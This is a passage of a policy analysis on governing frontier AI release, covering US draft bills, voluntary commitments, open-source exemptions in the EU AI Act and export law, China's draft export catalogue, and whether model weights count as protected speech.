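| Great American AI Act, June draft | Could be displaced for three years | Main tools are disclosure and independent verification |
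| FRONTIER Act, July | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports | Commerce can act first and justify its order afterwards |
| Senate draft, September | Probably overridden, with the extent unclear | The government can block a model, and the developer can sue |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Some state laws overridden, with wording under revision | The government must first show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

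Whether a government acts before or after release matters most for open weights. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, which was soon enough only because Anthropic could switch the model off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had copies by then. A government that has to win in court first might also act too late, unless a judge quickly ordered the developer to wait.

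The FRONTIER Act comes closest to combining an executive order's speed with a statute's limits. The bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally have to let the developer try to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding. If the developer demanded a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order.

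An order could restrict particular channels of access, so Commerce could permit a hosted service but forbid publishing the weights. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone who had independently downloaded a copy could keep using it.

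Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The invented developer that stood to lose $300 million by withholding a model would face an equal fine after 30 days:

30 × $10 million = $300 million

But a court might treat publishing weights as a single day's violation, with a fine of only $10 million. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations would then be the stronger deterrent.

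The bill sets a high threshold for danger because it defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and the flaw Anthropic described in June would probably not meet it. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order. But Commerce's June letter relied on export law and the danger of use by foreign intelligence services, so the department could argue that the bill's limits did not apply to another such letter.

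None of this is likely to become law quickly. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill.

### Do the newest voluntary commitments differ?

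The administration's voluntary review framework was due by 1 August. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that it was still unpublished, and described the arrangement as de facto licensing. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out. But a secret threshold does little to assure rivals that everyone faces the same rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that a voluntary scheme could fail if major developers don't join, its criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

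The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors are an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul pledge. Under separate agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the government's standards institute access to major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The companies also have a reason to cooperate that they lacked in Seoul, because they now know this administration is willing to pull a model from the market.

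But a company can abandon the accord, like those promises, without breaking a law. The Seoul pledge also had a deadline, which many signatories missed. The new deadlines cover teams, auditors and internal controls, but none determines when a company must withhold a model. Auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have to start by checking companies against the companies' own rules. The accord also can't displace state law, so signatories that count as large developers under the RAISE Act will have to comply with that act too from 1 January.

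## What do open-source exemptions leave free?

Some AI rules become lighter, or stop applying, once a developer publishes its model openly, so a developer that withholds a model can face duties it would escape by publishing. How much this matters depends on which duties an exemption removes and how capable a model can become before it loses the exemption. The EU AI Act has the most detailed exemptions, and US export law has the broadest. China proposed one in October 2026, while the frontier AI laws of California and New York have none.

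### Open systems under the EU AI Act

The Act regulates AI models separately from the systems that companies build on them, and it has an open-source exemption for each. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence from the whole Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its outright bans, or have transparency duties, such as a chatbot's duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

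This frees very little, because nearly all the Act's duties on systems fall within those exceptions. Someone who publishes an open-source program for sorting holiday photos is exempt, but they would have had hardly any duties even if they had sold it. An open-source program for ranking job applicants gets no exemption, because the Act treats recruitment as high-risk.

Article 25(4) contains a narrower exemption. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. People who publish tools and components under an open licence don't have to, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model.

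### Open models under the EU AI Act

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for open-source models. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and Article 54(6) removes that duty for open-source models too.

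According to *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, the reasoning for the exemptions is that open models contribute to research and growth and that their developers already tend to be transparent. The copyright duties remain because published weights reveal little about the data used to train the models.

None of the duties the exemption removes would have stopped a release. The exemption saves an open developer some paperwork, which is a mild reward for publishing. Losing the representative probably matters more to regulators, because the representative could have warned the AI Office about a foreign developer.

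Both exemptions end if the model has systemic risk. Its provider must then meet all the ordinary duties and the four extra ones in Article 55, because openness alone does not reduce the dangers of the most powerful models. This is a sensible place to draw the line for release restraint, since openness excuses providers from paperwork but never from a duty to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What the Commission means by open source

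A developer can call its model open source without meeting the Act's definition. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set conditions for the licence, how the developer makes money and what it publishes, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

| Condition | Compatible with the exemption | Disqualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Requiring credit or the same terms for copies; fair identity checks; proportionate safety limits | Allowing only research or non-commercial use; requiring a further licence above a certain number of users |
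| Money | Selling optional services or a more advanced version | Charging for the model; charging only commercial users; making paid support compulsory; offering the model only on a site that charges or carries paid advertising |
| Published information | Weights, architecture, and instructions that cover the model's abilities and limits | Withholding any of these |

A developer also loses the exemption if people must let it process their personal data for anything beyond what security strictly requires.

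The safety limits are the most relevant part for restraint. A developer may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, which could include weapons work, and still count as open source, provided the limits are specific and don't discriminate. But a licence can't stop somebody who is willing to break it. Identity checks are similarly weak, because a developer may verify the people who download a model from its own site but must let them pass copies on to others.

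The Commission requires less disclosure for the exemption than many open-source advocates want. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, adopted a definition of open-source AI in 2024 that requires training code and detailed information about the training data. The Commission requires neither, although the developer must still publish a summary of training content under the Act. But the Commission is strict about licences, so a widely used open-weight model may not qualify.

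### The rule applied to three models

The first model to try is a small one, with 8 billion weights. Its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens and publishes it under a permissive licence:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The guidelines generally treat a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations. This model is above that figure and far below 10^25, so it gets the exemption. A smaller model, with 1 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would take about 1.2 × 10^22 operations to train. It would normally not count as general-purpose, so its developer would not have the duties that the exemption removes.

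The open model from the earlier example of an EU release has 200 billion weights and took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train. The same permissive licence makes no difference here, because the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk.

Finally, suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and lets anyone download it but forbids commercial use:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

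The model is below the threshold for systemic risk, but its licence disqualifies it from the open-source exemption, so its developer has the same duties as one that keeps its weights private.

| Duty | Small open model | Large open model | Non-commercial licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
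| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Summary of training content | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | Do not apply | Apply | Do not apply |

Meta's Llama 3.1 licence shows that this last case is realistic. It permits most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Under the guidelines, a limit of that kind disqualifies even the small versions of Llama from the exemption.

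Nor does a model have to be weak to stay below 10^25. DeepSeek built R1, the near-frontier model that it opened to outside researchers in 2025, on a base model with 671 billion weights, of which only about 37 billion are active for any one token. The formula uses the active weights:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the threshold, not counting some further training that probably added little. DeepSeek published R1 under a permissive licence, and paying for hosted access is optional, so R1 looks like a good candidate for the exemption. The Commission could designate such a model as having systemic risk, which would end the exemption. If it did so after publication, the developer would take on duties for a model it could no longer withdraw from users.

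The exemption could also cover more models without an amendment. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the large open model in the table would normally qualify.

Two other features of the Act can work like exemptions. According to Freshfields, a developer puts a model on the EU market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. A university that publishes weights purely for research might therefore fall outside the model rules, whatever the model's size, though the Commission could dispute whether a very large training run was really non-commercial. A developer can also clearly exclude the EU market. If a company elsewhere then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes responsible for the model. Excluding Europe would make the licence too restrictive for the open-source exemption,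 but the developer would no longer need it.

### Published technology in US export law

American export law restricts publication much less. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department uses to control technology with both civilian and military uses, do not apply to most published information and software. Publishing here means making something available to the public without restricting how people pass it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. Anyone who does so can share the material with foreigners, at home or abroad, without an export licence. The exclusion has no upper limit on capability.

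The exclusion has exceptions, because Commerce still controls some files even when they are online. Since 2020 the regulations have covered files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, and they still cover some encryption software. Commerce has made no such exception for model weights. The exclusion also covers only the material itself, so an American who helps a foreign weapons programme use a published model can still break export law.

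In January 2025 the Biden administration applied this distinction in the first US export controls on model weights. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export the covered weights to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

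Commerce's stated reason was that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently" outweighed the risks. The word "currently" tied that judgement to early 2025, when no open-weight model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and left Commerce room to change it.

The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. Commerce reasoned that an adversary would have no motive to steal a model's weights when it could download a better model. The exemption was a competitor clause based on open releases, so each stronger open model would have exempted more closed models. Foreign releases counted too, so a Chinese company's release could have loosened controls on American weights.

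### How publishing could escape the control

Suppose that, under the January 2025 rule, an American developer wanted an Indian laboratory to study the weights of a closed model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and was stronger than any open one. India was not among the eighteen allies, so the developer could not simply send the weights, even if it had vetted the laboratory carefully. But if it posted them on a public website, the control would no longer apply, and both the Indian laboratory and a military laboratory in Beijing could download them.

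The rule gave developers little reason to publish a model they wanted to sell, because they could keep the weights at home and offer hosted access abroad. But it made intermediate forms of restraint harder, such as giving weights to a few trusted users, and did not restrict open publication, the least restrained option.

The exclusion is hard to fault for weights that are already public, because a licence requirement can't protect something that anyone can download. But before a developer publishes a model, a control could still keep the weights private, so the case for excluding that model depends entirely on whether the benefits of openness exceed the risks. A single exclusion for published models covers both cases, and a government that later decided to restrict publication would need to separate them.

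The rule did not last long enough for any of this to be tested. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block. The older exclusion for published technology stayed in place, and it matters again because Commerce has used export law against models with private weights, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

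*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The government retains some control over chips. When Commerce announced the end of the January rule, it also warned that exporters may need a licence for training chips if they know the resulting model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries such as China. This control can limit who trains the next model, but it doesn't affect weights that are already public.

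### No exemption in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act exempts open-source or open-weight models. A large developer that publishes a frontier model needs the same safety framework and report as one that hosts it. Most open developers are too small for these laws to cover. The compute behind R1, for instance, was about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which either law begins to apply. Publishing a model relieves a company above the thresholds of just one small duty, because SB 53 requires its framework to cover security only for unreleased weights.

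SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have made some allowances for open developers. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on the developer's duties for the new model. The bill would also have reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing its rules.

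These allowances did not exempt open developers. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than 3 × 10^25 operations, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the foreseeable dangers of modified copies and would have had to consider them before release. Open developers objected in large part for this reason, saying that nobody could guarantee what strangers would do with a model. But the bill required only reasonable care, and a developer knows before releasing a model that some people will remove its safeguards.

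California legislators were more accommodating in 2026 about a different technology, operating systems. A 2025 state law requires operating systems to ask users their age and pass an age range to apps, which suits Apple or Microsoft but not a volunteer project with no user accounts. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers won changes through a bill, AB 1856. Under the revised text, a distributor does not count as an operating system provider if its licence lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" the software. The bill also clarifies that the duties don't apply to people who only write components. Colorado took a similar approach.

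The exclusion in AB 1856 is complete, but it applies to age checks, not to the release of AI models. Slater draws the broader lesson that openness should not exempt anyone from regulation, but that duties should match what each party knows and controls. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, does something similar. It largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter rules for some organizations that look after open-source projects.

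This principle is sound, but it favours open model developers less than it favours volunteers who maintain an operating system. A developer has no control over its weights after publishing them, so duties to monitor every user would be pointless. Before publication it has complete control and usually knows more about the model than anyone else. Slater's test would therefore support lighter duties after an open release and is compatible with strict duties before it.

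### China's draft export catalogue

China has proposed a rule that treats open release as a kind of export. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) covers 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

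The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Xinhua reports that AI-driven generation of malicious code would be prohibited and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities restricted. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited list also includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Most other AI technology would remain free to export.

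How the draft would treat a restricted model depends on how it reaches users abroad.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence required, but can be automatic |
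| Installation on other machines abroad | Licence required |
| Open-source release | Licence required, but can be automatic |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The ministry said that automatic licensing would let exports proceed almost as soon as companies reported them. An open-source developer would have to notify the government while the weights were still private, but should not have to persuade it to allow the release. Unlike American export law, China's draft distinguishes technology that is already public from technology that a developer is about to make public.

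Automatic licensing can help only with restricted technology, because Chinese law does not allow licenses for exporting prohibited technology. If the prohibition extends to publication, as it seems to, a developer could not lawfully openly release a model trained on key sensitive national data. That would ban release in advance, which neither the EU nor any American state has done for general-purpose models. The prohibition is mainly meant to protect state secrets and China's technological position, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a model that helps people make biological weapons.

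The treatment of cyber capabilities comes closer to what safety researchers mean by release restraint. A model like GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai briefly held back in August, might now count as restricted technology, depending on the technical criteria in the final catalogue. But if the licence for an open release were automatic, the government would record the release without slowing it.

"Automatic" also describes how the ministry intends to use its power, and the ministry could become less lenient. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls could also loosen over time, since a commerce ministry spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced.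 Like the American exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one, that would limit controls to the frontier.

Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and by early December the ministries had not published a final catalogue. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains that exporters must meanwhile register any transfer of the listed technologies, including those already under way. The registration form asks for the recipient, destination and expected value, which are hard to specify for a model released free to anyone in the world.

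At least two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered anyway. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a report from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that both had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. MiniMax had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework by at least ten months. The comparison is a little unfair, since a registration form is much easier to produce than a safety framework, but Chinese developers respond quickly when their own government makes something compulsory.

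### Full, partial and conditional exemptions

A full exemption frees openly published material from every duty in a rule. A partial exemption removes only some of the duties. A conditional exemption ends if the model or its use exceeds a specified limit, or if officials withdraw the exemption. Several exemptions are both partial and conditional.

| Exemption | What it removes | What ends it | Type |
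|---|---|---|---|
| US exclusion for published technology | Export controls on the material | A new exception from Commerce | Full |
| US weights rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Export controls on published weights | The rule set no capability limit | Full |
| China's exclusion for public technology (draft) | Export controls | The draft sets no capability limit | Full, once the technology is public |
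| China's automatic licence for open release (draft) | The wait for approval, but not the licence | A decision by the ministry | Partial and conditional |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(12) | All duties on an open system | A high-risk or banned use, or a transparency duty | Conditional |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(2) | Two of the four ordinary model duties | Systemic risk | Partial and conditional |
| EU AI Act, Article 54(6) | The EU representative | Systemic risk | Partial and conditional |
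| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | Not applicable | Partial |
| AB 1856 | Age-signal duties on operating systems | A licence that bars copying, sharing or changes | Full |

The only full exemptions that cover AI models are in export law. Export controls are meant to keep technology inside a border, so they serve little purpose once anyone abroad can download it. The AI Act is meant to limit the harm a model can do, which publication may increase, so its exemption for open-source models excludes those that pose the most serious risks. A developer with a frontier model would therefore gain nothing under the AI Act by choosing an open licence, but could escape an American export control by publishing the weights.

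## Do open-source exemptions and free-speech law lock in open release?

An open-source exemption could make open release harder to restrict later, because companies that build products on exempt models have a reason to oppose new restrictions on them, and legislators may copy the exemption into other laws. American courts might also hold that the Constitution protects publishing weights, and an ordinary law could not override that ruling. Legislators could then find it very hard to require restraint even if models became much more dangerous.

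### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3.

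On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published an open letter to policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* gives Microsoft's figure of more than 270 by 3 August.

The list is good evidence that people who depend on open models will defend them. Some signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, but others, such as Uber, DoorDash and Spotify, mostly use AI in their own products. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, explains that the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed because most start-ups can't afford to train a very large model from scratch, so limits on open weights would make many of their companies more expensive to build.

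OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. Two days before it came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's wariness of open models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, thinks they reconsidered because their absence had become the focus of coverage. Their change of position resembles a norm cascade.

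But the letter's signatories only asked the government not to prohibit open weights. They did not commit to publishing any, and OpenAI and Google still keep their best models closed. In July, the idea spread that developers should be free to publish weights, which is weaker than the open-release norm that they should publish them. A developer that accepts the weaker idea can still withhold its own weights, but it can't easily support a legal ban on publishing them.

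Exemptions also did little to create this coalition. California and New York have no open-source exemption in their frontier AI laws, yet open models have hundreds of corporate defenders in the United States. Companies rely on open models because they are cheap and capable. But an exemption could deepen that reliance. The EU's exemption normally covers open models trained with up to 10^25 operations, and models trained within that limit improve every year, so European businesses may come to depend on exempt models with abilities that legislators never meant to exempt.

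### The case for openness

On economics, the signatories argue that open weights let an organization choose the right model for each job. A hospital can run a small, specialized model cheaply and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Cheap models also create competition among model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and software companies.

Local control may be the most persuasive benefit for a business. A company that runs its own copy keeps its data, adapts the model to its work and doesn't lose what it has built if a supplier changes its terms. This argument grew stronger in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and customers lost access within hours. A business with downloaded weights would have kept working.

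The signatories also argue for open weights on security grounds. Closed models can be breached, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If an economy relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, many more researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Defenders can also simulate attacks using models as capable as the attackers'.

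The last part of the case is about national position. Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI, and the signatories warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. If American developers stopped publishing, universities and businesses around the world would have even more reason to build on Chinese models, and the United States would have less influence over how developers make those models safe.

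This case is very strong for most models, which can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, but weaker for the most dangerous ones. Researchers who need to examine a frontier model's weights could get controlled access to them without an open release.

### The case against exempting a whole category

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

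Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He added that the tests would work only if they applied worldwide, including in China.

He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but not about defence. Someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. In that case, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that cybersecurity defenders need a better model first, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish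 fixing their software.

The main safety argument against exempting models simply because they are open is that openness doesn't make a model less able to help an attacker, and it leaves the developer unable to correct mistakes after release. A blanket exemption would therefore apply the lightest rules to the models whose faults are hardest to fix.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells hosted access and has never published a model's weights. Masnick accused it of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models good. The accusation has some merit. If a hosted model fails a safety test, its developer can add filters, but the developer of an open model may have to retrain it or keep it private. If no open model with dangerous knowledge could pass, the test would effectively ban publishing such models. Amodei answers that tests should settle the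 question, and that new training methods might make open models safer.

The two sides are closer than they seemed in the July argument. The signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but they call for rigorous evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. Both sides could accept a law that exempts weaker models and requires testing of the strongest. They would probably still disagree about how much evidence of harm the government should need before it stops a release, because people will already have downloaded an open model by the time anyone demonstrates its harm.

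Axios reported that on 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Companies that signed the open-weights letter therefore employ many people who want some form of restraint.

### Do exemptions spread from one law to the next?

Legislators and regulators do copy exemptions. When the Commerce Department put export controls on model weights in January 2025, it excluded published weights, much as older rules excluded published technology. Colorado took much the same approach as California to open-source operating systems.

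But lawmakers also copy laws that have no open-source exemption. New York based its amended frontier AI law on California's, which has none. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce forbid a developer to publish weights while allowing hosted access. So far, the precedents in American frontier AI law favour treating open and closed models alike. Export law, which excludes published material, is the main exception, but officials have overridden that exclusion before to control encryption.

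### Encryption and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in a paper and a short computer program. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, and officials said he did, even for the paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

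In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the program's source code, the text that programmers write, was speech under the First Amendment. She struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, which blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. That December President Clinton moved the controls to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the judge struck down the new rules too.

The Commerce Department already let people export most publicly available software freely, but not encryption software. A programmer could send a printed book of encryption code abroad without a licence, but needed one to send the same code on a disk or post it online.

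In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code could also operate a computer, but the majority held that a text doesn't lose its protection just because it has a practical function.

They then found three faults in the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which was almost no standard. They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they referred a case to the President. Applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

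The majority left open two questions that matter for AI. They took no position on object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They also didn't decide whether a direct and immediate danger to the country would have justified the restraint, because the government hadn't claimed that Snuffle posed one.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. By then the Clinton administration had announced that it would relax the controls. From January 2000, people could generally post encryption source code online without a licence if they told the government where to find it. The larger panel never ruled, and a district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

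The lawsuit was probably one reason the government relaxed the controls, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. American software companies had also complained for years that the controls sent customers to foreign rivals, and their complaints grew more persuasive as online commerce came to depend on encryption. Still, the controls lasted through most of the 1990s despite repeated defeats in court, so a restriction on publishing can survive legal challenges for years.

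### Are model weights speech?

The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, but other courts adopted parts of its reasoning. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The Second Circuit agreed in 2001 that code can be speech, but still upheld an order against distributing a program that bypassed DVD copy protection, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

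Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases don't extend to weights. Programmers read source code, but even an expert can't learn much by reading billions of weights, which mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Rozenshtein also argues that weights don't count as speech just because people can learn about a model by studying them. The paper borrows an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who points out that padlocks aren't all speech just because handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works.

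Rozenshtein developed the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They point out that no person writes a model's weights, and that developers design general-purpose models to produce countless statements that no one at the company believes or has thought of. They conclude that California's SB 1047 would have been constitutional because it restricted weights based on what they enable people to do. They compare the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

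Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He distinguishes the algorithms that run a language model from its weights, which he regards as data encoding a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose and arrange that collection, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expression. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He thinks it doesn't matter that nobody can read weights directly, because nobody can read the raw data in a digital photograph either.

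Paradis's point about photographs is a good answer to the claim that weights are unreadable, but a weaker answer to the argument about function. A government that bans a photograph normally objects to what it shows, while a government that restricts a model because it helps people make pathogens objects to what the model can do. If legislators restricted models for the political opinions in their output, Paradis would have the much stronger case, and his opponents accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be unconstitutional.

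Users may also have First Amendment rights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, but most people use hosted models and never need the weights. A ban on Americans using Chinese models such as Kimi K3 might be harder to defend against this argument than a limit on what American developers publish, because the Supreme Court has upheld Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda.

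Vagle wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) that it was still unclear whether model weights are speech. He recommended that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

### What a licensing law would need to survive

Free-speech law is especially awkward for release restraint because of timing. The government can prevent the spread of weights only by acting before publication, and a restriction before publication is what American courts distrust most. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights but probably does protect text that people use models to produce. They therefore set out what a licensing law would need if a judge applied free-speech rules to it:

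- Congress should pass it, because an agency that relied on an old statute for such a large new power would probably lose in court.
- Officials need clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- They must decide promptly.
- A developer that loses must be able to go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal, so the developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

Courts excuse a permit system from some of these safeguards if it has nothing to do with what people say.

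The law would also have to serve an important enough purpose. If it restricts models based on what they can do, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a restriction that reasonably fits it. Preventing mass casualties is clearly an important interest. If the law restricts models based on the content of their output, the government must meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Drafters may struggle to avoid strict scrutiny, because officials would test for biological danger partly by checking whether a model writes dangerous instructions.

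Mark and Scher believe such a law could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The case helps the government answer the objection that the harm is speculative. But the ban covered only help given in coordination with the groups, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone isn't coordinating with any terrorist group.

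An outright order against publishing particular information is harder to justify. The government normally has to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

By these standards the FRONTIER Act is fairly well designed, with its time limits, written findings and hearings. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic looks more like the encryption rules that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected, because it didn't specify the security concern. However, the letter restricted access to a hosted model, not publication.

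Any licensing agency could struggle to decide promptly. Even the long laboratory trial of biological risk that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results. If an agency had only a few weeks to prove that a model was dangerous, it might have to license many models whose danger it was unsure about.

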